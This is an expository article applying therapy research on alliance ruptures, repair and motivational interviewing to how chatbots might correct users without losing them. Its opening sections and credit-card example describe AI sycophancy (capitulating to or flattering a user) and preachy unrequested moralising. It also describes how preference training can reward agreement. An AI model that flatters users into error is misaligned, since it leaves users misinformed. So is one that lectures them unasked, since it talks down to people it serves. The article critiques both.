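# How conversational AI can disagree with users without driving them away: evidence from therapy ruptures and motivational interviewing

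## Background: disagreement, ruptures and sycophancy

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour a user's approval over accuracy or the user's own interests. Chatbots show it when they agree with people who are wrong, or drop a correct answer as soon as someone objects. Developers who try to train it away risk producing a chatbot that moralises or won't change its answer when the user makes a valid objection. Psychotherapists have worked on a similar problem for decades, since a therapist who never challenges a client may be of little use, but a clumsy challenge may drive the client away. Two lines of clinical research deal with this problem. One studies ruptures, which are strains in the working relationship between therapist and client. The other studies motivational interviewing, a counselling style first used with people who had drink and drug problems.

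### One mistake and three replies

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that he owes $4,000 on a credit card at 24 per cent a year. He believes the bank charges him no interest because he always pays the minimum. His girlfriend told him otherwise last night and he snapped at her. The chatbot answers that the minimum payment prevents late fees but does not stop interest. He replies, "I've done this for years and never had a problem. You sound just like her."

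The chatbot could now give in and say, "Fair enough. If it has worked for you all this time, the minimum is clearly fine." This would be capitulation, which means dropping a sound position because the user objects without giving a good reason. Nothing he has said bears on whether the bank charges interest. If he had added that the card was still in a zero-interest introductory period, the chatbot should have changed its answer.

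Or it could lecture: "Paying only the minimum is how people get trapped in debt. It's important to take responsibility for your finances, and to treat your partner with respect when she raises a valid concern." Little of this is false, but he did not ask for moral guidance, and a misunderstanding about card interest does not call for any. This is preachiness, meaning moral or cautionary comment that the user did not ask for and the situation does not need. A warning to someone about to mix bleach with an acid cleaner is also uninvited, but it isn't preachy because the situation needs it.

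A third reply disagrees and keeps the conversation going: "I can see why it looks that way, since the bank never complains when you pay the minimum. It does still charge interest on the rest, about $80 a month on $4,000 at your rate. Your last statement should have a line for it. Do you want to check whether I've got that right?" This reply keeps the correction and gives him something to do other than argue. Motivational interviewers have a similar routine for giving information. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, an article on veterinary practice, describes it as Ask-Provide-Ask. The practitioner finds out what the client already knows and asks permission before adding to it. The man in this example is invented, so experiments are needed to show whether real users take such replies better than a lecture.

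The chatbot would also have been sycophantic if it had agreed with the man from his first message, before he had objected to anything. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive or uncritical validation of what a user asserts. It distinguishes informational, cognitive and affective sycophancy, in which the system affirms a factual claim, an evaluation or a feeling, respectively. By this definition, a sycophantic reply can be accurate. The chatbot could truthfully praise the man's discipline for never missing a payment and still leave his mistake uncorrected. Saying that a chatbot is "trying to please" is shorthand at best because, as the paper points out, human flatterers usually want something, whereas AI sycophancy results from training data, training objectives and design choices.

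One of those training objectives is people's approval. In preference training, people compare replies to the same message and pick the one they like better. Developers then adjust the model towards the preferred replies, often using a second model trained to predict those preferences. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the model can learn that preference too.

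### The working alliance and its ruptures

The usual account of what holds therapist and client together comes from Edward Bordin, a psychologist at the University of Michigan. Bordin (1979), in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, took an idea from psychoanalysis and restated it so that it would fit any kind of therapy. A working alliance has three parts:

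- Goals: the two agree on what they are trying to change.
- Tasks: they agree on what each will do about it. A patient in psychoanalysis says whatever comes to mind, while a patient in behaviour therapy might keep a tally of the times he stood up for himself.
- Bond: they trust each other enough for the work at hand. Bordin thought that the kind of bond varies with the work, so that a therapist who hands over a form for daily records builds a different one from a therapist who shares personal feelings.

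Bordin called the alliance "one of the keys, if not the key" to change. He expected the idea to apply to teachers and students, to community groups and their leaders and, with a slight extension, to parents and children, all of which are relationships between people. Later research has linked the alliance to outcomes in therapy. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes*, a systematic review, cites a meta-analysis of 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients that found a correlation of 0.28 between a stronger alliance and a better outcome. This moderate correlation does not by itself show that the alliance improves outcomes, since patients who are already improving may well think better of their therapists.

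An alliance rupture is a strain in any of the three parts of the alliance, from a slight loss of cooperation to an open break. Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag (2022), in *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World*, concede that there is "too much confusion" about the word because clinicians have used it for so many things. Staying close to Bordin, they define a rupture as a disagreement between therapist and client over their goals or how they work together, or a worsening of their bond.

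A factual disagreement is not on that list, so the man and the chatbot can disagree about card interest without a rupture. The strain may come from the goal, if he wanted support in a quarrel and got a lesson in finance. It may also come from the task, if he wanted a yes or no and didn't want to dig out a statement. "You sound just like her" suggests strain in whatever bond they have.

Clinicians distinguish two types of rupture, withdrawal and confrontation. In a withdrawal rupture, a person moves away from the other person or the work of therapy, for instance by giving short answers, changing the topic or agreeing insincerely. In a confrontation rupture, a person moves against the other person or the work, for instance through complaints, rejection or attempts to take control. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) specify in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* that the client,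 the therapist or both may make these moves, and that a single rupture can combine both types.

Withdrawal is easier to miss than confrontation. In *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems* (Lundahl and Burke, 2025), Brad Lundahl, a trainer in motivational interviewing, recalls defending a psychological report to a supervisor, who told him that he was being resistant. He stayed quiet because further protest would have confirmed the charge, even though his silence suggested that he agreed. A supervisor who counted only open objections would have scored that as a success. Muran and colleagues interpret withdrawal as a way to protect the relationship at one's own expense, and confrontation as a way to protect oneself at the relationship's expense. A chatbot that capitulates outwardly resembles a person withdrawing, and one that lectures is closer to a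 person confronting, but the theory behind these terms concerns human needs, and applying that part to chatbots would require a separate argument.

Repair is whatever the therapist and client then do to restore cooperation and trust. They can do this without giving up the disputed point. In one approach that Muran and colleagues describe, the therapist explains the reason for a task better, and both agree to continue with it.

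### Two meanings of "confrontation"

In rupture research, "confrontation" usually means a client moving against the therapist, but in addiction treatment it means a therapist challenging the client. White and Miller (2007), in *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, quote a mild definition of the second sense, direct and "reality-oriented feedback" about the client's own thoughts, feelings or behaviour, and then describe much harsher practices. At Synanon, a community of former addicts that Charles Dederich founded in California in 1958, members attacked and ridiculed one another in group sessions. By the mid-1970s more than 500 American programmes had copied the model. Hazelden, a treatment centre, adopted a "hot seat", in which one patient sat in the middle while the group went through a list of 23 items, 22 of them character defects. By 1985 Hazelden was publicly disowning the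 approach.

"Confrontation" can refer to the therapist's behaviour or the client's, and a reader who confuses the two will mistake a finding about one for a finding about the other. It is safer to call the therapist's behaviour "therapist confrontation" and the client's a "confrontation rupture". Both can occur within the same minute. White and Miller describe a loop in which a counsellor accuses the client, the client gets defensive, and the counsellor takes the defensiveness as proof of denial and accuses harder.

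### Motivational interviewing and the righting reflex

Motivational interviewing developed partly in reaction to the confrontational addiction counselling of the time. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* contrasts that confrontation with the method's empathic response to a client's arguments against change. Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, define motivational interviewing as a way of talking with people about change and growth that strengthens their own motivation and commitment. The counsellor draws out the client's reasons for changing and avoids supplying them.

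Motivational interviewing assumes that most people who ought to change something have mixed feelings about it. A drinker may tell a counsellor that alcohol is causing problems but also that it feels good. The first statement is change talk, what a client says in favour of changing, and the second is sustain talk, what a client says in favour of staying the same. Lundahl and Burke distinguish both from discord, which is friction between client and counsellor. Discord is the closest term in motivational interviewing to a rupture. Sustain talk can occur even when client and counsellor are getting on well.

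The counsellor has to hold back the righting reflex, the urge to immediately correct whatever seems wrong, whether by advice, argument or warning. In Psychwire's *The Righting Reflex*, a training video with an accompanying article, Rollnick gives the example of a mother who watches her child struggle with a puzzle and steps in to say which piece goes where, so the puzzle gets done without the child learning anything. He adds that giving advice skilfully is different from giving in to the reflex.

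*Measuring a motivational interviewing practice orientation in criminal justice practitioners* describes a questionnaire for criminal justice staff that contrasts confrontational answers with motivational interviewing. In one example, a young man wants to stay sober but can only afford to live with a brother who drinks all the time. The confrontational answer reminds him that his brother will not be serving his sentence for him. The motivational interviewing answer begins "Part of you really wants to stay clean" and acknowledges that the brother makes it hard, but does not tell him that his living arrangements are fine. SAMHSA's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), guidance from the US agency for substance abuse and mental health services, states explicitly that accepting a client does not mean agreeing with everything the client says, so the method is not sycophantic,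 at least on paper.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Motivational interviewing still fits chatbots awkwardly. Miller and Rollnick warn that a helper who sets out to correct someone is already making a mistake, but when a user gets a fact wrong, the chatbot has something to correct. How much this matters depends on what the disagreement is about.

Whether a minimum payment stops interest is a question of fact, and the card statement settles it regardless of the man's years of experience. Testers can fairly easily count how often an AI gives in on such questions because they know the right answer in advance.

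Whether he was unfair to snap at his girlfriend is a judgment about conduct that no document can settle, and the chatbot has heard only his side. It can still say that she seems to have been right about the interest and that he might owe her an apology. But a tester needs an outside standard, such as other people's judgments of the same story, before calling the opposite reply sycophantic.

Whether he should empty his savings to clear the card is a question about what to do. The answer depends partly on facts, since the card almost certainly costs him more than the savings earn, and partly on what he wants and can live with, since he may sleep badly with nothing in the bank. Motivational interviewing applies mainly to this kind of question. Miller and Rollnick's principle that people are experts on themselves makes sense for a decision about his own money, but not for the bank's rules on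 interest. SAMHSA tells counsellors not to argue or try to persuade clients that the counsellor's position is correct. A chatbot that applied this literally to the factual question would leave the man's error uncorrected.

The clinical evidence is also more about behaviour than belief. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, an article on curbing the impact of misinformation, recommends motivational interviewing for its record in changing health behaviour. It cites a trial in which teenagers with diabetes achieved better blood sugar control than a comparison group. This is a good result for health, but it does not show that the same style would correct a false belief.

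### Why staying is an ambiguous measure

Retention means whether a person stays in therapy or keeps using a system. It is easy to count, and it matters to clinicians because people can't benefit from sessions they don't attend. The review of interpersonal coordination cites studies that link a weak alliance with clients deciding on their own to end therapy. But a treatment can retain more people without producing better outcomes among those who stay. White and Miller describe a 1978 trial in which a confrontational group for problem drinkers had four times the drop-out rate of a behavioural group, but outcomes did not differ significantly among the patients who finished.

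Leaving can also be a good sign. Miller and Rollnick recall that in their early research, people who had resolved their reluctance often changed without further professional help, though an attendance record would count them as dropouts.

With chatbots, the larger worry is that people will stay because the system flatters them. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer made people feel better and rate it more highly, even when they recognised the praise as insincere or inaccurate. Bordin described a similar arrangement between people in a footnote about prisons. Staff and inmates typically settle on an alliance to get through their time together with as little upset as possible. Both sides keep to it, but the reform that the prison exists to bring about does not happen. The man with the credit card could have an alliance like that with a chatbot that tells him he is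 right, and could return to it every time his girlfriend raises the subject. His usage would be high, but someone would have to check whether he was still paying interest a year later to find out whether the chatbot had helped him.

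## What recorded therapy sessions show about ruptures and repair

Researchers record therapy sessions because what happens in them can't be learned from attendance figures. Trained observers then review the recordings to identify ruptures and how the therapist responded.

### How observers code a session

One common tool for rating ruptures and repair is the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS), developed by Catherine Eubanks, Christopher Muran and Jeremy Safran. They wanted a system that graduate students could use without first transcribing every session (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*). According to *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* (Schenk, Fürer and colleagues, 2020), coders work through a session in small units, such as five minutes, one minute or a single speaking turn. They note which of 14 rupture markers and ten kinds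 of repair attempt appear, and how significant each marker is. They also rate how far the therapist and patient resolved their ruptures.

Seven of the markers belong to withdrawal and seven to confrontation. Muran and Eubanks (2020), in *The Science of the Therapist Under Pressure*, illustrate them with short exchanges, from which these examples come:

| Type | Marker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Denial | Looks upset but says "It's nothing, I'm fine" |
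| Withdrawal | Minimal response | Shrugs when the therapist asks how something felt |
| Withdrawal | Abstract communication | Answers a question about being turned down with remarks on modern society |
| Withdrawal | Storytelling or change of topic | Starts a long story about work when the therapist raises the goals of therapy |
| Withdrawal | Deference and appeasement | Sits stiffly and says "Yes, absolutely" to a homework task |
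| Withdrawal | Mismatch of words and feeling | Smiles brightly while talking about sadness |
| Withdrawal | Self-criticism or hopelessness | Sighs and says "What's the point?" |
| Confrontation | Complaint about the therapist | Says there is nothing useful to be had from this therapist |
| Confrontation | Rejecting what the therapist does | "That's irrelevant," in reply to a question about insomnia |
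| Confrontation | Complaint about the activities | Sees no point in keeping written records of thoughts |
| Confrontation | Complaint about the arrangements | Objects that one session a week is too little |
| Confrontation | Complaint about progress | Says that nothing has changed in four weeks |
| Confrontation | Self-defence | Takes a remark about change as a suggestion of being unstable |
| Confrontation | Control or pressure | Demands a direct answer and no "fancy therapist talk" |

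The man with the credit card told the chatbot that it sounded just like his girlfriend, which a rater would probably mark as a complaint about the therapist.

Schenk and colleagues print a coded exchange between a therapist and a 16-year-old with borderline personality disorder, a condition that makes close relationships unstable. The therapist asks how the patient is, what happened and whether anything is wrong. The patient gives seven answers, most of them some version of "no" or "I do not know". The coders marked four of these as minimal responses and one as denial. The therapist then says that the two of them seem stuck and wonders whether all these questions feel like pressure, which the coders marked as a repair attempt.

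Shrugs are easy to spot, but some other markers require the coder to judge why the patient is doing something. A story counts as withdrawal only if the patient is telling it to avoid something. One of Eubanks's patients kept retelling the story of her life, so Eubanks began interrupting to ask why she was telling it again. Sometimes the patient agreed that she had drifted off. At other times she pointed to a new detail and explained why it mattered. The retelling was a rupture on some days and ordinary therapeutic work on others, and Eubanks could tell which only by asking the patient, which coders can't do.

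For most of its history, the 3RS described ruptures mainly by what the patient did, although its developers always held that both people produce them. *Renegotiating tasks or goals as rupture repair* (Muran, Eubanks and colleagues, 2022) describes a revision that also covers what the therapist does. A therapist can withdraw by becoming passive or digressing into theory, and can confront by criticising the patient or taking over the session. Coders using the revised version also record whether the therapist and patient are working together.

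### Deference

Deference is the hardest rupture marker to catch because the patient seems to be cooperating. In Muran and Eubanks's example, a therapist suggests that a patient keep track of her thoughts about asking for a raise, and she says it sounds like a good idea. The coder marks a rupture because the patient is sitting very stiffly and looks uncomfortable, which a transcript of her words would not show.

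Muran and colleagues argue that respectful disagreement can be part of good collaboration, whereas superficial, deferential agreement isn't collaboration. A patient who says "I don't see the point of this exercise" has at least raised a doubt that the therapist can discuss with them.

A patient's friendliness can also hide withdrawal. Luo, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), in *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology*, applied a modified 3RS to famous training films in which a patient called Gloria has one session with each of three well-known therapists. They coded ruptures in half-minute segments and separately rated how warm and how dominant each person was. In the session with Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, Gloria's withdrawal went with warmth, not with the cold, submissive behaviour they had expected. One session with one patient cannot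 show how common this pattern is, but it does show that rating warmth alone may miss a rupture.

Questionnaires have a related weakness, because a patient who cannot tell a therapist that the homework is useless may not say so on a questionnaire either. In *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher*, a review of his own field, Muran (2017) recalls an early study in which patients whose main trouble with other people was being too friendly and submissive rated the early alliance more highly. He asks whether patients' ratings measure the alliance or compliance.

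### How common ruptures are

Muran's review covers eight studies that used patients' post-session reports to estimate how often ruptures occurred. The estimates ranged from 25 to 68 per cent of cases. Observers found ruptures much more often. They saw withdrawal in every session using both the 3RS and a similar instrument, the Collaborative Interactions Scale. They saw confrontation in 91 per cent of sessions with the 3RS and 43 per cent with the Collaborative Interactions Scale.

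The patients' percentages are shares of cases, meaning whole courses of treatment or at least the part the researchers sampled, while the observers' are shares of sessions. Counting by case should raise the patients' figures, because one session with a rupture is enough for a case to count. The gap between patients and observers is therefore probably wider than it looks.

A second reason is how researchers identify ruptures from questionnaires. Most of these studies never asked patients about ruptures. Patients rated the alliance, and the researchers looked for a sudden drop, which some defined as one point on the scale and others as a fall well below the patient's own average. A patient who is slightly guarded every week gives steady ratings, so this method finds no rupture, while an observer would record one every time. Two of the studies did ask directly whether there had been any tension,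 misunderstanding or disagreement, and their figures, 37 and 42 per cent, are in the same range.

Patients may also fail to notice a rupture, or notice it and prefer not to mention it. Safran and colleagues describe a study in which patients and observers judged the same sessions. Five patients in psychodynamic therapy reported ruptures in 42 per cent of 151 sessions, while judges who read the transcripts found rupture markers in 77 per cent. There was no significant association between the two sets of reports, which suggests that patients and observers were noticing partly different events. If patients only had a higher threshold, observers should also have marked most of the sessions that patients reported, and the two sets would have been associated. Some strains are not visible to an observer, and some of what an observer marks may not have troubled the patient.

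Therapists tend to report more ruptures than patients do. In a trial of three treatments for personality disorders, 56 per cent of therapists and 37 per cent of patients reported at least one rupture in the first six sessions. But therapists also miss things. Muran and Eubanks cite a study of cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety in which observers' ratings of patients' resistance matched the patients' view of the alliance better than the therapists' ratings did.

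Rupture rates can differ between studies even when they use the same instrument. Schenk and colleagues used the 3RS on the complete treatments of ten adolescents with borderline personality disorder and found at least one rupture in 72 per cent of sessions. That is lower than the near-universal rate in the adult study that validated the system, even though researchers generally expect more ruptures in patients with personality disorders.

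A figure of 100 per cent for withdrawal means that a careful observer can find some moment of holding back in almost any hour of therapy, which is no cause for alarm. A supervisor therefore learns very little from the presence of a marker, and needs to know how often markers occur, how serious they are and what happens next.

### Repairs that get the work going again

Some repairs take only a sentence or two. Muran calls these immediate strategies, and lists four:

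- Clarifying a misunderstanding. A patient has gone quiet because she felt criticised. The therapist says she can see how her remark came across that way.
- Giving the rationale. The therapist explains better what a written record of thoughts is for.
- Changing the task or goal. A patient says she already knows what she is thinking, so the two of them work out a form of record that makes more sense to her.
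- Validating. The therapist acknowledges that it is understandable to feel anxious in the session.

Only one of the four requires the therapist to drop something they had proposed, and changing the task can leave the goal unchanged. The therapist drops the thought record, but the patient still keeps track of her thinking.

Muran and colleagues looked for these moves in six cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to test and revise unhelpful thoughts. From each case they selected one session in which the alliance had dipped and one in which it had recovered. They had already worked out three sequences that a repair might follow, and a panel of 12 experts had approved them. In the recordings, therapists used most of the expected moves but didn't follow the sequences. They used the moves in almost any order, trying one, dropping it and going back to another.

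In all six cases the therapist first tried again to get agreement on the original task, and one more attempt was sometimes enough. Several therapists kept trying without success, which the coders called "headbanging" and treated as a rupture on the therapist's side. Still, four of the six cases reached agreement on the original task after the therapist explained the reason for it and persisted. Persistence became a problem when therapists kept pushing in the same way.

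In one of these cases, the therapist kept the same point but changed how they put it. A woman believed that her boyfriend was judging her for her weight. The therapist challenged this directly, asking what in his words had made her hear a judgment, and she pushed back. The therapist then asked her to imagine a man who accepts her as she is, and whether it would be a problem if he told her she looked better after she lost weight. She stopped and began to consider that she might be reading thoughts into her boyfriend that he did not have. The therapist was still suggesting that she was misreading him, but she could now examine the idea without having to admit, in the middle of an argument, that she was wrong.

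Muran and Eubanks review older studies in which some therapists responded to a difficult exchange by doing more of whatever their school had taught them. Cognitive therapists challenged the patient's distorted thoughts harder, and psychodynamic therapists offered more interpretations of the relationship. This resembles the righting reflex, except that it comes after the patient has objected.

### Talking about the conversation itself

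In other repairs, the therapist and patient discuss the strain itself. Muran calls these repairs expressive, and Muran and Eubanks call them exploratory. The main technique is metacommunication, a term from the psychologist Donald Kiesler for talking about a conversation while it is happening. The therapist might describe their own reaction, ask how the patient feels about the session, or admit to having contributed to the difficulty.

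Safran and colleagues describe Liz, a deferential 26-year-old patient with a history of depression and of relationships with domineering men. She seemed cooperative, but her therapist noticed that he kept asking her concrete questions to keep things running smoothly, and he began to doubt that she was engaged in what she was saying. He could have kept asking, or gone silent to force her to take over, though he thought silence might start a power struggle. Instead he told her what he had noticed and said he worried that his questions kept her from talking about what mattered to her. She said she didn't know and asked what he thought. He said they each seemed to be asking the other to take the lead. She answered, "You're the doctor." This led them to her need to know exactly what he wanted so that she would not disappoint him.

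Muran and Eubanks suggest immediate repair when therapy has just begun and the bond may be too weak for a long discussion, when the patient does not want such a discussion, or when the patient is in great distress and needs relief first. They suggest exploratory repair when therapist and patient are so stuck that nothing else can proceed, or when the rupture seems to repeat a problem the patient has with other people.

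They also distinguish between the two types of rupture in exploratory repair. A patient who withdraws keeps quiet about what they want, so the therapist helps them say it outright, even when they want the therapist to stop. A patient who confronts the therapist has no trouble saying what is wrong, so the therapist listens to the complaint without becoming defensive, accepts responsibility for whatever part is fair, and finds out whether hurt or disappointment lies behind the anger.

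The immediate strategies are harder to match to a type of rupture. Changing the task seems reasonable when a patient openly complains about it, because she has said what is wrong. It is riskier with a deferential patient, who may accept the new task as insincerely as the old one. This reasoning rests on theory, however. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* that researchers lack precise evidence on which repair strategy works for which type of rupture.

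### The stage model

Safran and Muran had set out the exploratory route in 1996 as a model with four stages:

1. The therapist notices the rupture and draws the patient's attention to it.
2. The two explore the feelings that came with it.
3. If the patient shies away from this, the therapist turns to the avoidance and explores that.
4. They identify what the patient needed from the therapist when the rupture began.

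Patients in a withdrawal rupture typically move from hedged complaints to plain self-assertion, while those in a confrontation rupture move from anger through disappointment to a more vulnerable wish for care. Muran and Eubanks stress that actual repairs repeat these stages several times, often over more than one session, and that an attempt at repair can cause another rupture. A therapist who says she feels some distance between her and the patient may be asked, "Are you saying that I'm doing something wrong?" She then has to address this new strain, because continuing to discuss the old one would make the patient feel more misunderstood.

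The model is influential but rests on little evidence. Safran and Muran built it from 16 sessions in eight cases of one kind of therapy. They coded the sessions for how patient and therapist behaved towards each other and how emotionally involved the patient was. Muran notes that the 1996 paper and a later book together had over 2,000 citations, and calls the lack of a large follow-up study a "longstanding regret". Safran and colleagues acknowledge that independent investigators had not replicated the findings.

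Other groups have since analysed repairs in the same detail, with even smaller samples. Several agree that the therapist should acknowledge the rupture and explore it. In a study of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, however, therapists repaired ruptures by moving to a topic or task that suited the patient better, without having to mention the strain. In the six cases that Muran and colleagues examined, therapists also mostly acknowledged the difficulty only by doing something about it. These findings suggest that therapists need to notice a rupture but may not always need to mention it.

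### The patient and the Super Bowl show

Muran illustrates metacommunication with a vignette from an actual session. A young woman arrives excited about the Super Bowl half-time show, where the musician M.I.A. had raised her middle finger. The therapist says he didn't know about it. She replies that she should have expected this from him, because he doesn't care about the things that matter to her.

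At this point he could retreat, by apologising for everything or changing the subject, or he could argue that of course he cares. At each turn he finds something else to do:

1. He tries to understand what she means. She cuts him off with a flat "no!"
2. After an anxious silence he tells her, "I'm really hesitant to say anything right now." Keeping quiet would have been a retreat, and asking again would have been a push. He reports truthfully what her "no" has done to him.
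3. Her manner changes and she draws back. He could take this as the end of the quarrel, but he asks what she is feeling. She is anxious about how he will react to her anger.
4. He acknowledges that he disappointed her. This concedes something that plainly happened, and it is a smaller admission than agreeing that he doesn't care. He encourages her to go on, and she says she is embarrassed and afraid that he will reject her for having spoken so strongly.
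5. He steers the conversation back to her disappointment in him, although her fears had given him an easy way out of it. She tells him that he sometimes fails to recognise what is important to her and doesn't take her seriously enough.
6. She marvels at M.I.A.'s audacity and says that she both wishes and fears to be "an empowered woman". He recognises this conflict and how it may have surfaced in the exchange they have just had. She appears to agree.

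The rupture begins as confrontation, turns into withdrawal at the third step and returns to the complaint at the fifth, so the therapist has to change approach twice within a few minutes. The complaint also becomes more precise. He could only deny "You just don't care" or grovel, but he can act on being told that he sometimes misses what matters to her.

Muran refers readers to a video demonstration. The Center for Alliance-Focused Training hosts such clips on its *Clinical tools* page and describes them as unscripted re-enactments of real ruptures, with the investigators playing the therapists and their students playing the clients. The clips are good for teaching the method but are not evidence that it works.

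### When the therapist really does disagree

Nobody disputed that the Super Bowl therapist had missed a television programme, and he had no correction to defend. Eubanks describes a harder case of her own, with the patient who kept retelling her life story. One day the patient called her boss "cruel" for making a request that Eubanks thought perfectly reasonable. Eubanks had been interjecting for some time without effect, and she suddenly felt she could not sit through the rest of the session. She told the patient that they seemed to be having two separate conversations, with a wall between them.

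When the patient asked what she meant, Eubanks said she thought the patient was being unfair to her boss and was having trouble at work partly because she considered the job beneath her. The patient remarked that Eubanks was usually so gentle, and asked why she hadn't said this before, since they had been discussing these problems for a long time.

Eubanks then kept her opinion of the boss but conceded that she had been holding back. She said that it had taken her time to form a view, and that she had been trying to protect the patient and their relationship when she should have treated the patient as a grown woman. When she asked what it was like to hear this, the patient thanked her for being honest and said it reminded her of her mother, who would give her "a kick in the seat of the pants" when she needed one.

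The peace lasted only until the next session, when Eubanks tried to find out what the patient wanted from her and the patient mostly dodged, by changing the subject, telling stories and being deferential. The account is also Eubanks's alone, and another patient might have walked out. But the case shows that agreeing with someone to protect the relationship can strain it once they find out, because the patient complained about the months of tactful silence and not the criticism.

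### What to do during a rupture and what to leave for later

Most experienced therapists would probably have advised Eubanks to delay her remark about the job. Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), in *Clinical Consensus Strategies to Repair Ruptures in the Therapeutic Alliance*, surveyed clinicians from different schools of therapy in three rounds. First, 69 therapists submitted descriptions of ruptures. Then 177 therapists wrote how they would respond, and the researchers identified the strategies behind their answers. Finally, 134 peer-nominated experts rated how effective each strategy would be, and about 22 of them judged each situation.

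The experts agreed that, during a rupture, therapists should validate the client's experience and explore the rupture. They generally gave lower ratings to strategies aimed at change, such as altering how the client deals with other people or pointing out patterns in the client's behaviour, thoughts or emotions, but thought these would be effective in later sessions. A therapist can therefore follow this advice without dropping the point, for example by telling a client that it makes sense to feel criticised, finding out what hurt, and returning to the criticism next week.

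The survey records the opinions of respected clinicians who rated written descriptions. Nobody checked their ratings against what happened to actual patients, so their agreement could come from seeing the same thing work or just from reading the same books. Safran and colleagues do offer some outside support for the clinicians' caution about pointing out patterns. They cite growing evidence that therapists can do harm by frequently linking what happens in the session to the patient's other relationships.

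### What coding can and cannot show about cause

Coded recordings can show what happened in a session and in what order, which end-of-session questionnaires can't do because they reduce the hour to one score. In the film of Gloria with Fritz Perls, a founder of Gestalt therapy, Luo and colleagues found that confrontation ruptures predicted that Gloria would be colder at later moments. This makes it less likely that her coldness came first and caused the ruptures. It doesn't show that the ruptures made her cold, because something Perls did throughout the session could have caused both.

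The same difficulty affects any claim about repair. When a patient cooperates after a therapist explains a task, the explanation may have worked, or the patient may have been about to cooperate anyway. Therapists also choose their responses to fit the patient. If they save long, exploratory repairs for the worst ruptures, those repairs will seem to succeed less often than quick clarifications, even if they are just as effective.

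Schenk and colleagues describe a comparison in which observers coded the sessions of 15 patients with personality disorders and 15 with other psychiatric conditions. The patients with personality disorders had more ruptures, and their therapists were more hostile and less clear. Therapists' hostility may cause ruptures, but it may also be a response to patients' attacks. These therapists also made more supportive attempts to deal with ruptures. They probably did so because there were more ruptures to deal with, though the totals alone could be misread as showing that support causes ruptures.

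Most samples are also small because coding takes so much time, and Muran and colleagues deliberately picked cases in which the alliance had recovered. We can learn from such cases what a repair looks like, but not how often the same moves fail. To find out whether a particular reply repairs a rupture, researchers would have to assign the reply at random at the moment of strain. That is hard to arrange with a distressed patient in therapy, but much easier when a chatbot is giving the replies.

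## Whether repair predicts recovery and staying in therapy

Researchers have compared ruptures and repairs with how patients fared and whether they stayed in therapy, because recordings of single sessions cannot show whether a repair still matters once therapy is over.

### Ruptures and outcomes

Most of these studies report a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means that ruptures don't help predict how a patient did, while an r of −1 or 1 means that they predict it perfectly. If half of 200 patients do well, and the 200 are split equally into those with more ruptures and those with fewer, an r of −0.2 would mean that about 40 of the 100 patients with more ruptures do well, compared with about 60 of the 100 with fewer.

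The first meta-analysis of ruptures and outcomes, by Babl and colleagues (July 2026), pooled 18 correlations from four studies with 301 clients. It found r = −0.21, so clients with more ruptures, or more severe ones, tended to do worse.

Only four studies could be included, because 23 of the 27 that met the other criteria did not report how ruptures and outcomes were related. Twelve of the 18 correlations come from a single study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, and some of these link more ruptures to better outcomes. Observers in that study rated ruptures in sessions 3, 9 and 15. In sessions 3 and 9, more ruptures went with less improvement in how the young people got on with others. In session 15, more ruptures went with greater improvement on that measure (r = 0.30) but less improvement in borderline symptoms (r = −0.43).

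This study is weak evidence that patients who argue with a therapist near the end of therapy have learned to stand up for themselves. With 44 people, chance alone produces a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.30 about one time in twenty, and the study included twelve correlations.

Babl and colleagues caution that ruptures may not cause poor outcomes, because clients who are already doing badly may have more ruptures. They also could not test whether repair made a difference because of how the original studies reported their results.

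### Repair and outcomes

The researchers who developed the 3RS have pooled the studies of repair twice. The first analysis, by Safran and colleagues in 2011, covered only three studies with 148 patients and found that patients with a repaired rupture did better (r = 0.24). The link was significant only in the smallest study, which had 25 patients. The second, led by Eubanks and first published in 2018, covered 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found r = 0.29, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.47. At that correlation, about 65 of the hundred imaginary patients with repairs would do well, compared with about 35 of the hundred without.

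Nobody assigned these patients to have their ruptures repaired, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The correlation also varied with when researchers measured repair. Schenk and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.13, not quite significant, for early sessions, but 0.38 for the whole treatment. They find this encouraging. Early sessions may mostly reflect the relationship difficulties patients bring with them, while later ones may reflect more of what patient and therapist have built together.

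A less encouraging explanation is that improving and staying in therapy make repair more likely. Patients who are already improving by the later sessions may find it easier to forgive a therapist, and patients who stay longer have more chances to repair a rupture. If a patient quits in week four, a rupture that the therapist might have repaired in week five stays unrepaired.

### Training therapists in repair

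A stronger test is to teach therapists to repair ruptures and see whether their patients do better. In the 2018 meta-analysis, six studies with 276 trainees compared therapists who had this training with therapists who did not. Patients of the trained therapists did slightly better (r = 0.11, or about 55 in a hundred doing well against 45), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The finding about training is weaker than the one about repair, but it is better evidence of cause and effect. The repair studies show which patients did better. In the training studies, researchers changed what therapists learned and then looked for a difference, which is more relevant to anyone hoping to teach repair. However, some of these studies were not randomised, and some compared the same therapists before and after training.

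The weak result has at least two possible explanations. Repair may do less for patients than the correlation suggests, or the training may not have produced much repair. The 2011 review describes an example of the second. In a project at Vanderbilt University, therapists' skills got worse in some respects after training, and most of them never reached basic competence in the therapy they were learning.

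There are also too few studies to rule out a useful effect. The confidence interval for training runs from −0.09 to 0.30, so it includes slight harm, no effect and an effect as large as the correlation for repair. Boswell and colleagues point out that the earlier meta-analysis, from 2011, did find a significant benefit. But its estimate was 0.15, or 0.11 without one outlying study, which is close to the newer one. The main difference is that the newer estimate is less certain.

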